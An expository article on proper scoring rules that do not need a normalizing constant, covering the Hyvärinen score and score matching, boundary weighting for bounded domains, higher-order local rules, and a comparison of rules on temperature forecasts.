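# Proper scoring rules that do not require a normalizing constant

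## Scoring rules, honest forecasts and the normalizing constant

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast against what later happened. The forecaster states a distribution Q over the possible outcomes, an outcome x occurs, and the rule returns a number S(x, Q). Most recent authors treat that number as a loss, so lower is better, though some influential older papers use the opposite sign. The idea came from meteorology, where Glenn Brier proposed a quadratic rule in 1950, wanting one that would not reward dishonest forecasts. I. J. Good followed with a logarithmic rule in 1952. Economists have since used such rules to encourage people to report their beliefs honestly, and forecasting platforms such as Metaculus use them to grade their users. Statisticians also use them to fit models, by choosing the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data. *Proper scoring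 rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews both uses.

For a continuous quantity, such as a temperature or a position, the standard choice is the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome. It requires a density that integrates to one. Many models supply only a positive function proportional to their density, and the missing factor, the normalizing constant, can take far too much computation to find. Several families of scoring rules work without it, but they have drawbacks that are easier to understand after the ordinary theory.

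### Honest forecasts

Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, set the problem up as a game against Nature. The forecaster believes P, quotes Q, and Nature then reveals x. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected loss from quoting Q is the average of S(x, Q) over outcomes drawn from P:

S(P, Q) = E[S(x, Q)], with x drawn from P.

A rule is proper if S(P, P) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if equality holds only when Q = P. A forecaster therefore cannot improve their expected score under a proper rule by misstating their belief, and under a strictly proper rule any misstatement makes the expected score worse.

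A forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7. The Brier score is (q − x)², where q is the quoted chance and x is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. The log score is −ln q if it rains and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. The expected losses below weight the rainy case by 0.7 and the dry case by 0.3.

| Quoted chance of rain | Brier: rain / dry | Expected Brier | Log: rain / dry | Expected log |
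|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 / 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 / 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.357 / 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 / 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.105 / 2.303 | 0.765 |
| 1.0 | 0 / 1 | 0.30 | 0 / infinite | infinite |

The Brier and log scores both give the honest quote the lowest expected loss, but they penalize other quotes differently. Under the Brier score, hedging to 0.5 and exaggerating to 0.9 each add 0.04 to the expected loss. Under the log score, exaggerating adds 0.154 nats (the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural), nearly twice the 0.082 that hedging adds, and claiming certainty risks an infinite loss.

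A small change can make a scoring rule improper. With the absolute distance |q − x| in place of the squared distance, the expected loss becomes 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. A forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 0.7 therefore does best by announcing that rain is certain.

Every proper rule S has an associated entropy and divergence. The entropy H(P) = S(P, P) is the expected loss of an honest forecaster who knows P, so it measures how hard the outcome is to predict. The divergence d(P, Q) = S(P, Q) − H(P) is the expected extra loss from forecasting Q when the true distribution is P. For a binary event, the Brier entropy is p(1 − p) and the divergence is (p − q)², which gives the 0.21 and 0.04 in the example. For the log score, the entropy is Shannon's and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under P of ln(p(x)/q(x)). An evaluator who has only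 outcomes usually cannot split a forecaster's average loss into these two parts, because H(P) is unknown. But H(P) is the same for two forecasters facing the same outcomes, so it cancels in the difference between their average losses.

An honest forecast minimizes the expected Brier loss for a geometric reason. Plotted against the true chance of rain p, the Brier entropy is an arch, p(1 − p). The expected loss from a fixed quote is a straight line in p, since it is a weighted average of the rainy loss and the dry one. For the quote 0.9 the line is 0.81 − 0.8p, which touches the arch at p = 0.9 and lies above it everywhere else. There are a great many proper rules, because any concave curve has tangent lines like this and so yields one. Gneiting and Raftery proved a general version of this correspondence in 2007. The choice of rule matters, since Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules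 can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

In statistics and machine learning, "score" often means the gradient of the log density, as in "score-based" generative models, rather than the value a scoring rule assigns to a forecast. Calling the gradient the "log-density gradient" avoids confusion.

### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is a property of a record of forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, across all the occasions on which they issue a given forecast, the outcomes follow the forecast distribution. For example, it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, and does not depend on the outcomes.

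In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 0.3 chance of rain every morning is calibrated but nearly useless, with an average Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster, who says 0.9 on a quarter of the days and 0.1 on the rest, is also calibrated but averages 0.09. Waghmare and Ziegel show that expected loss equals miscalibration, minus discrimination (how far the forecasts, once corrected for miscalibration, improve on the base rate), plus the uncertainty of the outcome itself. Here the uncertainty is 0.21, the second forecaster's discrimination is 0.12, and neither forecaster has any miscalibration. A proper score measures the whole sum, so a good average score does not by itself show that a forecaster is calibrated.

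### The normalizing constant

A flexible way to build a density is to start from a function E(x), the energy function, and set

q(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(y)) dy.

Low energy means high density. The exponential keeps everything positive, and division by Z, the normalizing constant, makes the total equal to one. With E(x) = x²/2 this gives the standard bell curve, and Z is √(2π), about 2.507. Taking logarithms,

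−ln q(x) = E(x) + ln Z.

So the log score of such a model is the energy at the outcome plus ln Z. The energy takes one evaluation of E, but computing ln Z requires an integral over all possible outcomes.

For some energies, such as that of the multivariate normal, the integral has a formula in any dimension. When E is a neural network, there is generally no formula, and computing the integral on a grid quickly becomes infeasible as the dimension grows. A grid of 100 points may be enough for one axis, but ten axes at the same resolution need 10²⁰ points. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible configurations, roughly 10²³⁶. Random points don't solve this problem, because nearly all the probability of a useful model lies in a tiny part of the space that they miss. Waghmare and Ziegel call the computation "prohibitively expensive even for moderately high dimensions". There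 are better ways to estimate Z, but they introduce their own errors.

Fitting a model has the same problem, since Z usually changes with the parameters. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper local scoring rules*, give an example in which x is drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1 but kept only with probability k(x). The density of the kept values is proportional to k(x) exp(−(x − θ)²/2), and the constant is an integral that depends on θ in a complicated way. Maximum likelihood, which fits the parameters by optimizing the log score, then typically has no closed-form solution, even in one dimension.

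Normalization is harder for conditional forecasts because each context requires a separate integral. A weather model forecasts tomorrow's weather given today's, and a world model in machine learning forecasts the next state of an environment given the present state and an action. If c is the context, the forecast is q(x | c) = exp(−E(x, c)) / Z(c), where Z(c) is the integral for that context. Adding any function b(c) to the energy leaves every forecast unchanged, because the factor exp(−b(c)) also appears in Z(c) and cancels. The raw energies of outcomes in two different contexts are therefore not comparable.

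People call three different things "unnormalized". The first is a function whose integral is finite but unknown. Such a function determines exactly one distribution, and the rules discussed here exist for this case.

A function may also have no finite integral, so that it cannot be normalized into a probability distribution. Examples are a positive constant on the whole real line and exp(−E) for any energy E that is bounded above on an unbounded space, which can easily happen with a neural network. Bayesian statisticians sometimes use such functions deliberately, as improper priors. The constant is then arbitrary rather than unknown, and Dawid and Musio use rules that ignore it to choose between models. However, such a function is not a valid forecast, and a rule based on derivatives may still give it an ordinary score.

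Finally, some energies only rank outcomes. If training only required observed outcomes to have lower energy than alternatives, then 2E meets that requirement as well as E does. But the two imply different odds. A difference of 1 in E means odds of about 2.7 to 1 under exp(−E) and 7.4 to 1 under exp(−2E). The modeller must choose one of these as the forecast before applying a scoring rule.

The energy score, a rule computed from distances between samples and the outcome, is named for its resemblance to potential energy in physics. It has no special connection with the energy E(x).

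### Why the constant cannot simply be dropped

Suppose an evaluator omits the normalizing constant Z and scores a model by −ln f(x), where f = exp(−E) is the unnormalized density. A forecaster who multiplies f by 10 lowers the loss by ln 10, about 2.3 nats, on every outcome without changing the normalized distribution. The forecaster can repeat this without limit, so no forecast, including the honest one, minimizes the loss.

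This matters even if nobody cheats. A training method that ignores Z does not fix the overall level of E, so two models with identical forecasts can differ by any amount in average energy. In the conditional case, the level can shift independently in each context.

Parry and colleagues use calculus to show why the log score needs the normalizing constant Z. Suppose we minimize the expected log loss −∫ p(x) ln q(x) dx over functions q. To first order, a small change δq at the honest forecast q = p changes the loss by −∫ δq(x) dx, which is zero if the total mass stays fixed and negative if it grows. The honest forecast is therefore a minimum only because q is constrained to integrate to one. For the rules that avoid Z, the corresponding change is zero for any small δq, with or without the constraint, given suitable behaviour at the boundaries.

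Penalizing total mass by adding the logarithm of the integral of f removes any gain from multiplying f by 10, but the result is the log score again, which still requires Z.

### Bernardo's result

Perhaps some other rule, equally simple, would be less sensitive to the constant. There is an attraction in rules that depend only on the probability given to what occurred. As scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* puts the case, such rules judge a forecast on what happened and not on what could have happened but did not. Unfortunately there is essentially only one of them. The standard reference is Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, a paper about choosing experiments by the information they should yield. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, state the result for a finite set of more than two outcomes: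 a rule that depends only on x and q(x) is proper if and only if it has the form

S(x, Q) = a(x) − λ ln q(x), with λ > 0.

The term a(x) does not involve the forecast and λ only sets the units, so this is the log score.

With three or more outcomes, a smooth proper rule s(q(x)) that treats all outcomes alike and gives less loss for more probability on the outcome must be logarithmic. The honest forecast q = p must minimize the expected loss Σ p(x) s(q(x)) subject to the probabilities summing to one, so p(x) s′(p(x)) must be the same at every outcome x. Any two probabilities t and w that sum to less than one can occur in the same distribution, so t s′(t) = w s′(w). Any two values of t can be compared with the same sufficiently small w, so t s′(t) is constant. This constant is negative because loss falls as probability rises, so s(t) is −log t up to a positive scale factor and an additive constant.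 With two outcomes, the second probability is always 1 − t, so the condition only compares t with 1 − t, and the Brier score and many other rules satisfy it.

A scoring rule that depends only on the unnormalized value f(x), and does not change when f is multiplied by a constant, cannot depend on f at all. Dawid and colleagues state formally that no nontrivial proper rule of this kind exists.

A scoring rule that doesn't depend on the normalizing constant can still be hard to compute. The spherical score divides −q(x) by the square root of the sum of q(y)² over all outcomes y. Multiplying q by 10 doesn't change the score, so it doesn't require Z, but it still requires a sum over the whole space. A rule that is easy to compute must also avoid such sums or estimate them.

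The remaining option is to use more than the value of q at the outcome. The derivative of ln q(x) is −E′(x), because ln Z does not vary with x. Z also cancels in the ratio between two outcomes, q(y)/q(x) = exp(E(x) − E(y)), which suits discrete outcomes, where there is nothing to differentiate. The evaluator can also use samples instead of the density, and some algorithms can draw them using only the gradient of E. For derivatives on the real line, Parry and colleagues found new proper rules whose highest derivative is of any even order, but none of odd order. The simplest stops at the second derivative. Aapo Hyvärinen proposed it in 2005 to fit models whose normalizing constant he could not compute.

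## The Hyvärinen score

For a forecast with density q over d continuous quantities, the Hyvärinen score is

S(x, Q) = Δ ln q(x) + ½ |∇ ln q(x)|².

Here ∇ ln q(x) is the log-density gradient, the vector of slopes of ln q along each axis at the outcome x. The Laplacian, Δ, adds up the second derivatives along each axis, so Δ ln q(x) measures how sharply the log density curves at x. Since ln q(x) = −E(x) − ln Z, and ln Z does not vary with x, both kinds of derivative remove it:

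S(x, Q) = ½ |∇E(x)|² − ΔE(x).

An evaluator can compute the Hyvärinen score from the energy function alone. This also holds for conditional forecasts. The derivatives are with respect to the outcome, not the context c, so ln Z(c) disappears, along with any term b(c) the modeller has added to the energy.

In one dimension the score is ½E′(x)² − E″(x). A steep energy slope at the outcome raises the loss, because the forecast gave much more density to values a short distance away. Upward curvature lowers the loss, so the score is lowest when the outcome lands at a sharp minimum of the energy. At a maximum the slope is also zero, but the downward curvature raises the loss.

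### Derivation

It is not obvious that this formula rewards honesty. The explanation starts from a distance between two log-density gradients, which many authors call the Fisher divergence:

d(P, Q) = ½ E_P |∇ ln p(X) − ∇ ln q(X)|².

The distance is never negative. If it is zero, the two gradients agree wherever outcomes occur. If the possible outcomes also form one connected region, ln p and ln q differ only by a constant. Both densities integrate to one, so the constant is zero and Q = P.

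This distance can't serve directly as a score, because it contains ∇ ln p and nobody knows p. Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, found a way to remove it. In one dimension, write u for the derivative of ln p and w for the derivative of ln q. Expanding the square gives

d(P, Q) = ½ ∫ p u² dx + ½ ∫ p w² dx − ∫ p u w dx.

The first integral doesn't involve the forecast. The second is the average, over real outcomes, of something the evaluator can compute. Only the third is a problem, since it mixes u with w. But u = p′/p, so p u is just p′, and integration by parts gives

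−∫ p′ w dx = −[p w] + ∫ p w′ dx.

The bracket [p w] is the value of p(x)w(x) at the upper end of the line minus its value at the lower end. If p(x)w(x) goes to zero at both ends, the bracket vanishes and

d(P, Q) = E_P[w′(X) + ½ w(X)²] + ½ E_P[u(X)²].

The expression in the first expectation is the Hyvärinen score. In d dimensions, we apply the same argument to each coordinate and sum the results. If p′ also vanishes at both ends, setting Q = P gives the rule's entropy, H(P) = −½ E_P|∇ ln p(X)|². The expected score of any forecast exceeds this entropy by d(P, Q), so the rule is strictly proper for forecasts that meet the conditions.

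The condition at the ends causes trouble in practice, and authors state it in different ways. When Parry and colleagues introduce the rule, they require the log-density gradient to vanish far from the origin, and Waghmare and Ziegel repeat this requirement. Taken literally, it would exclude the normal distribution, since the gradient for N(0, 1) is −x, which is unbounded. The proof only needs the product p(x)w(x) to vanish, and for two normal distributions it does, because p(x) shrinks far faster than x grows. Parry and colleagues acknowledge this later in their paper.

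The energy must also be smooth. Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units, which output zero below a threshold and increase linearly above it. An energy function built only from these units is piecewise linear. Its second derivatives are zero within each piece and don't exist at the boundaries between pieces, where all the curvature is. A program that computes the score for such a network will return only ½|∇E|², which a constant energy minimizes. Networks with smooth units avoid the problem.

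### Score matching

Hyvärinen presented his formula as a way to fit models, such as models of natural images, not to grade forecasts. The usual methods for models with an unknown constant were Markov chain Monte Carlo, which simulates draws from the model and which he considered very slow, or approximations that could be poor. He proposed choosing the parameters that minimize the average of S over the data. He called this score matching because it matches the model's log-density gradient (the other meaning of "score") to that of the data. Dawid and Musio point to a 1993 paper by Almeida and Gidas as a precedent, and Charles Stein had already used the same integration by parts to estimate the error of statistical estimators. Dawid and Lauritzen first interpreted the formula as a scoring rule, also in 2005, and extended it to curved outcome spaces, such as directions on a sphere.

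For a normal model with mean μ and variance v, the average score is the average of (x − μ)²/(2v²) − 1/v. The minimum is at the sample mean and the sample variance, which are also the maximum likelihood estimates. Hyvärinen proved that the two methods agree for normal distributions in any dimension, and used the example to explain what the second derivatives do. Without the term −1/v, the best fit would have infinite variance, as it would if one maximized the unnormalized density exp(−(x − μ)²/(2v)). This term is the Laplacian, which lowers the score when the log density is more sharply curved and so prevents the model from going flat, as Z does in the log score.

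For other models, score matching and maximum likelihood give different estimates. Hyvärinen simulated samples of 500 to 16,000 points from a four-dimensional model with a known normalizing constant and fitted the model both ways. The errors from score matching shrank as the sample grew but stayed slightly larger than those from maximum likelihood. When he drew the data from a somewhat different distribution than the model assumed, score matching did slightly better. He then used score matching to fit a model with 200 filters and an unknown constant to image patches of 8 by 8 pixels, and it found 200 distinct filters. This shows that score matching can run on such a model, though there was no likelihood to check the fit against.

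Parry and colleagues use the rule to get an estimator for their selection problem, where a draw x from N(θ, 1) survives with probability k(x). With κ(x) = ln k(x), the energy is (x − θ)²/2 − κ(x), and the score is ½(x − θ − κ′(x))² plus terms that don't involve θ. Minimizing the average gives

θ̂ = the average of xᵢ − κ′(xᵢ).

This estimator can be computed without an integral in one pass over the data, and its expected value is exactly θ. Suppose k(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so that low values mostly go missing. Then κ′(x) = 1 − k(x), the chance that a value x goes missing, and the estimator subtracts that chance from each surviving value before averaging.

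### Forecasts with the wrong spread

Suppose the outcome follows N(0, 1) and the forecaster quotes N(0, c), with variance c. The energy is x²/(2c), so the score is x²/(2c²) − 1/c. Its expected value is 1/(2c²) − 1/c, and the divergence is ½(1 − 1/c)². For the log score, the divergence is ½(ln c + 1/c − 1).

| Variance quoted, c | Expected Hyvärinen score | Excess over the truth | Excess log loss (nats) |
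|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 4.00 | 4.50 | 0.81 |
| 1/2 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.22 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 1.81 |

The honest forecast has the best expected score under both rules, but the Hyvärinen score penalizes overconfidence much more heavily, relative to underconfidence, than the log score does. Its penalty for stating a quarter of the true variance is 16 times its penalty for stating four times the true variance, compared with about 2.5 times under the log score.

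The Hyvärinen score is also very lenient towards vague forecasts. Suppose the true distribution is a standard normal and the forecast is a normal with mean zero and variance c. The gradient of the true log density is −x and that of the forecast is −x/c. As c grows, the forecast's gradient shrinks to zero and the divergence approaches ½, while the log loss keeps growing with ln c. The two rules can therefore rank forecasts differently. A forecast with variance 100 narrowly beats one with variance ½ under the Hyvärinen score, but its excess loss under the log score is about twelve times as large.

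This disagreement concerns spread. If the forecaster has the right variance, 1, but centres the forecast on m instead of 0, the penalty is m²/2 under both rules. This agreement depends on the units of measurement, because changing them changes the Hyvärinen score.

### Functions that are not distributions

Suppose the forecaster submits f(x) = 1 on the whole line, which is not a valid forecast because its integral is infinite. Its derivatives are all zero, so its Hyvärinen score is 0 for every outcome. When outcomes come from N(0, 1), this is worse than the score of the true distribution, which is −0.5 on average, but much better than that of N(0, ¼), which is 4 on average. The flat function scores better than every normal forecast centred on zero whose variance is less than half the true variance.

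An even stranger function, f(x) = exp(x²/2), also scores better than N(0, ¼), with an expected score of 1.5. This function rises without limit away from zero, so it makes larger values of |x| more likely.

Both examples are consistent with strict propriety. The divergence from P is zero only for functions proportional to p, which are all integrable, so no function with an infinite integral can match p's expected score. But most forecasters do not report p exactly, and an invalid forecast can score better than a valid but overconfident one.

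Jewson and Rossell (2021), in *General Bayesian Loss Function Selection and the use of Improper Models*, use this property deliberately. Their main example is Tukey's loss, which is used for regression when the data contain outliers. It resembles squared error for small residuals and is flat beyond a cutoff, so an outlier has limited influence on the fit. If we treat the loss as an energy, the corresponding density levels off at a positive height in both tails, so its integral is infinite. This rules out methods that compare models by their likelihoods or need to sample from the model. The Hyvärinen score still works, and Jewson and Rossell use it to choose between Tukey's loss and a normal model, and to set the cutoff from the data, where practitioners have often relied on rules of thumb. They prove that, with enough data, their criterion selects the candidate closest to the truth in Fisher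 divergence.

They interpret such a function as giving relative probabilities. The ratio f(y₀)/f(y₁) is how much more likely the outcome is to fall near y₀ than near y₁, and it makes sense even when the integral of f is infinite. This interpretation is reasonable for choosing a loss function, but grading forecasts of events requires actual probabilities, so the grader has to check separately that exp(−E) has a finite integral. One way to guarantee this is to require the energy E to be a fixed positive multiple of |x|² plus a function bounded below.

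That check makes little difference to the scores. N(0, 1,000,000) is a valid distribution, and its expected score here is about −0.000001, practically the same as the flat function's. The score would still be lenient towards vague forecasts even if every forecaster submitted a valid distribution.

### Outcomes with an edge

The boundary condition can fail for quantities that can't be negative, such as waiting times, prices and concentrations. Suppose the forecast density is proportional to exp(−ax) for x > 0. The energy is ax, with slope a and zero curvature, so the score is a²/2 for every outcome. A forecaster gets the lowest loss by quoting a rate a as close to zero as possible, whatever they believe. Parry and colleagues observe that fitting the rate this way gives an estimate of zero for any data, which they call "clearly nonsensical".

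The derivation does not apply here because the product p(x)w(x) does not vanish at x = 0, where the density with true rate a₀ equals a₀. The expected score of the forecast minus that of the truth is therefore the divergence, ½(a − a₀)², plus a boundary term, a₀(a − a₀). When a is below a₀, the boundary term is negative and larger in magnitude than the divergence, so the forecast has a lower expected score than the truth.

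A hard cutoff breaks the selection estimator in the same way. If an instrument discards every value below zero, κ′(x) is zero for all the values it keeps, and the estimator becomes their plain average, which is about 0.80 when θ = 0.

The repair is to weight the gradients by a function h(x) that vanishes at the edge. Starting from ½ E_P[h(X)(u(X) − w(X))²] and integrating by parts as before gives the score

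S_h(x, Q) = ½ h(x)E′(x)² − (h(x)E′(x))′.

The boundary term now contains h(x) as a factor and disappears at x = 0. With h(x) = x, the exponential forecast scores ½a²x − a. The mean of x is 1/a₀, so the expected score is a²/(2a₀) − a, which is lowest at a = a₀. If the true rate is 1, forecast rates of 0.5, 1 and 2 have expected scores of −0.375, −0.5 and 0. Under the unweighted rule they score 0.125, 0.5 and 2, so the lowest rate gets the best score.

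The same weight also corrects the estimator for the hard cutoff. Minimizing the average weighted score over the n surviving values gives θ̂ = (Σxᵢ² − n)/Σxᵢ. When θ = 0, the expected value of each square is 1, so the estimate is close to zero in a large sample.

Hyvärinen's 2007 extension to non-negative data uses h(x) = x². *Graphical Models for Non-Negative Data Using Generalized Score Matching* notes that this is equivalent to taking logarithms of the data, which maps the positive numbers onto the whole real line, and then applying the original method.

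Weighting by x² gives large values too much influence, since an outcome of 10 gets a hundred times the weight of an outcome of 1. For the exponential model, the weight x² gives the estimate 2Σxᵢ/Σxᵢ², which needs about twice as much data as maximum likelihood for the same accuracy. The weight x gives one over the sample mean, which is the maximum likelihood estimate. Both *Graphical Models for Non-Negative Data Using Generalized Score Matching* (2018) and *Generalized Score Matching for Non-Negative Data* (2018) replace x² with other functions, and the first favours functions that level off or grow slowly.

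### Bounded domains

Many quantities have more than one boundary, such as proportions, which must be positive and add up to one, or the joint angles of a robot arm, which each have limits. In several dimensions the weight can be a matrix that shrinks in some directions and not in others. Researchers have usually picked a weight for each kind of region, such as the distance to the nearest boundary, and then checked that the boundary term vanishes.

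In *Generalised Score Matching on Convex Domains* (September 2026), Shetty, Mahajan and Seelamantula derive the weights from minimum probability flow, an earlier fitting method that compares the model's density at each observed point with its density at neighbouring points. The normalizing constant cancels in each comparison. They work on convex regions, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. As the neighbourhoods shrink, the method becomes a weighted version of the Hyvärinen score, and the size and shape of the neighbourhoods determine the weight. Every sufficiently smooth, positive definite weight arises in this way. They also prove that the resulting score is strictly proper among densities that satisfy the boundary conditions.

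The experiments take weights from barrier functions, which engineers use to keep an optimization within its constraints. Near a flat face of the region, these weights vanish in the direction across the face but not along it, so they discard less information than a weight that vanishes in every direction. One test used a ten-dimensional normal distribution restricted to points whose coordinates are positive and sum to less than one. With 800 observations, the better barrier had a median squared error of 0.0045 for the mean, against 0.0070 for the best earlier method. In a test on ten proportions, the corresponding figures were 0.153 and 0.230. A different barrier performed best in each test, so users still have to choose between them.

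The error depends heavily on how quickly the weight fades near the boundary. When Shetty and colleagues made it fade too quickly, the error rose moderately because the method ignored useful observations near the edge. When they made it fade too slowly, the median error for one set of parameters rose to about ten times its minimum. For two models whose gradients met the boundary condition without any weight, the original score generally did better than the weighted ones. They also fitted a distribution on a ball surrounded by a separate shell, using a weight designed for the whole convex region around both. This weight was not zero at the inner boundaries, and more data did not reduce the error.

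The weight also determines which mistakes count. A forecast that is badly wrong only near the edge loses very little if the weight there is close to zero. Evaluators who use different weights may rank the same forecasters differently, so an evaluator should choose the weight before seeing the forecasts.

### The cost of the Laplacian

Automatic differentiation gives the whole gradient of a neural network's energy in one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as evaluating the energy. The Laplacian takes more, since it generally needs a further pass for each dimension, or 12,288 passes for a 64 by 64 pixel colour image. This may be acceptable when evaluating a finished model, where each outcome is scored once, but rarely in training, which repeats the calculation at every step.

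Random projections reduce the computation needed to evaluate ΔE, which is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, the matrix of second derivatives of E at the outcome. If the entries of a vector v are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average of vᵀHv is exactly ΔE, because the off-diagonal terms average to zero. A program can compute Hv with about one extra pass. Sliced score matching builds on this idea. The estimate is unbiased, so the expected score does not change and the rule stays proper, but the projections add noise to each score.

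Denoising score matching avoids second derivatives. It adds normal noise with variance σ² to each data point x to get a blurred point x̃, and trains the model's log-density gradient at x̃ to match (x − x̃)/σ², which points back towards the original. On average this target equals the log-density gradient of the blurred data, so the method minimizes the Fisher divergence from the blurred distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel trace many recent advances in machine learning to models based on score matching. Image generators known as diffusion models are commonly trained with the denoising version.

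The blurring matters more for grading forecasts. If outcomes follow N(0, 1) and the noise has standard deviation 0.5, the blurred outcomes follow N(0, 1.25). A forecaster who honestly quotes N(0, 1) has an excess loss of 0.025, while one who quotes N(0, 1.25) has none. To keep the rule proper, the evaluator must either ask for forecasts of the blurred outcome or use so little noise that the difference is negligible. The second option makes the targets very noisy.

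## Other local scoring rules, for continuous and discrete outcomes

The Hyvärinen score belongs to a large family of proper scoring rules that do not depend on the normalizing constant. A scoring rule on the real line is local of order m if it depends on the forecast only through the density and its first m derivatives at the outcome. The log score has order zero and, by Bernardo's result, is the only proper rule of that order. The Hyvärinen score has order two. Parry and colleagues worked out which proper rules exist at higher orders.

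They considered smooth, positive densities on an interval and looked for rules under which the honest forecast is a stationary point of the expected loss, meaning that a small change to it makes no first-order difference. Every such rule has the form

S(x, Q) = −λ ln q(x) + s₀(x, Q),

where s₀ is what they call a key local rule. Key local rules exist for every positive even order and for no odd order. All of them are homogeneous, so multiplying the density by a constant leaves their value unchanged.

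Adding the log score to the Hyvärinen score with any positive weight λ, perhaps to penalize vague forecasts more heavily, adds a term λ ln Z. The combined score then requires the normalizing constant Z. A local rule on the line therefore either requires the constant or does not depend on it at all, however many derivatives the rule uses.

### How the classification works

Suppose a forecaster who believes P changes the honest forecast q = p by a small amount δq. The derivatives of q change as well, but integration by parts turns every term into a multiple of δq itself. If the boundary terms vanish, the expected loss changes by ∫ A(x) δq(x) dx, where

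A = q ∂S/∂q − (q ∂S/∂q′)′ + (q ∂S/∂q″)″ − …

The total probability stays at one, so δq integrates to zero. The change in expected loss is then zero for every allowed δq exactly when A is constant in x. For the log score, A is −1.

The value of A can't depend on the forecast either. Given any two densities, a third can match the first near one point and the second near another, and A must be the same at both points. Subtracting the right multiple of the log score therefore leaves a key local rule, meaning one with A = 0 for every forecast. Parry and colleagues show by algebra that every such rule is homogeneous.

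They also give a recipe for producing these rules. For order two, take a function φ(q, q′) that doubles when both of its arguments double, and set

S(x, Q) = ∂φ/∂q − (∂φ/∂q′)′.

The choice φ = −½q′²/q gives the Hyvärinen score. Its derivative with respect to q is ½(q′/q)², and its derivative with respect to q′ is −q′/q. The recipe therefore gives ½(q′/q)² + (q′/q)′. Since q′/q is the slope of ln q, this is the formula from the previous section.

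The rule is proper if φ is concave and the boundary terms vanish. Integrating by parts, the expected score is

S(P, Q) = ∫ [p ∂φ/∂q + p′ ∂φ/∂q′] dx,

with both derivatives of φ taken at (q, q′). The integrand is the height at (p, p′) of the plane that touches φ at (q, q′). A concave function lies below its tangent planes, so the integrand is at least φ(p, p′), with equality when q = p. The same geometry made the Brier score proper, where the tangents were straight lines above an arch.

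If φ depends on derivatives up to order t, the recipe differentiates up to t more times, so the score generally has order 2t. The highest derivative drops out if φ is linear in it, but then some φ of lower order produces the same score, so the order is always even. Parry and colleagues expect the order-two rules to be the most useful in practice.

A change of variable, such as taking the logarithm of a positive outcome, turns each key local rule into another of the same order. The family as a whole doesn't depend on the units of measurement, although the Hyvärinen score does.

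### Rules of order two

Ehm and Gneiting (2012), in *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two*, rigorously characterize the order-two rules for densities that are positive everywhere and have four continuous derivatives. The tails of these densities must fall faster than any power of x, and the derivatives of their logarithms can grow no faster than some power of x. Normal and logistic densities and their mixtures qualify, but heavy-tailed densities such as Student's t do not. Positivity matters because if two densities are zero at the same point, their logarithms can have equal slopes everywhere else even though the densities divide their probability differently between the two sides.

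Write w for the slope of ln q at the outcome. If g is a concave function of the slope, then

S(x, Q) = g(w) − w g′(w) − w′ g″(w)

is a proper rule, and its entropy is the average of g over the slopes of the true log density. The Hyvärinen score has g(w) = −½w². More generally, g can also depend on x, which adds a term, and the rule can include a multiple of the log score. Ehm and Gneiting prove that every sufficiently smooth proper rule of order two has this general form. At order one they find only the log score again.

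This formula shows that other local scoring rules share the Hyvärinen score's leniency towards vague forecasts. As a normal forecast becomes wider, its slope and curvature at any outcome approach zero, so its score approaches g(0). The penalty for vagueness therefore levels off for every g that doesn't depend on x.

The choice of g does affect the treatment of outliers. For a normal forecast, the Hyvärinen score grows with the square of the distance between the outcome and the mean, so a few bad misses can dominate an average. Ehm and Gneiting propose g(w) = −ln cosh w as an alternative, which grows only linearly for large slopes. The resulting log-cosh score is

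S(x, Q) = −ln cosh w + w tanh w + w′(1 − tanh² w).

For the forecast N(0, 1), w = −x and w′ = −1, which gives the following losses.

| Outcome x | Log score | Hyvärinen score | Log-cosh score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 1.42 | −0.50 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 5.42 | 3.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 50.92 | 49.00 | 0.69 |

The log-cosh loss never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, for this forecast, so a corrupted measurement can't distort the average loss much. But the loss is hardly larger for an outcome ten standard deviations away than for one three standard deviations away.

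The log-cosh score also penalizes overconfidence only mildly. Suppose outcomes follow N(0, 1) and the forecaster quotes N(0, c). As c shrinks to zero, the excess expected loss approaches 0.27, while under the Hyvärinen score it grows without limit. As c grows, the excess under the log-cosh score approaches 0.37. In these units, the log-cosh score therefore penalizes near-certainty about the wrong value less than extreme vagueness, though the order can reverse in other units.

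### A comparison on weather forecasts

Ehm and Gneiting compared local and nonlocal rules on 23,691 forecasts of surface temperature in the Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead in the spring of 2000. The forecasts were based on a set of five runs of a weather model. Bayesian model averaging turns these into a mixture of five normal densities. Ensemble model output statistics, or EMOS, fits a single normal density whose mean and variance depend on the runs. As a baseline, they used a normal density with the mean and variance of the five raw predictions.

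Each method was scored with three local rules and two nonlocal ones, the quadratic and spherical scores. The quadratic score extends the Brier score to densities, and both nonlocal scores need an integral of q² over the whole line. The Hyvärinen score used in this comparison is twice the one defined here.

| Rule | Raw ensemble | Model averaging | EMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 21.4 | 2.502 | 2.486 |
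| Hyvärinen | 11,400 | −0.113 | −0.118 |
| Log-cosh | 0.230 | −0.0572 | −0.0595 |
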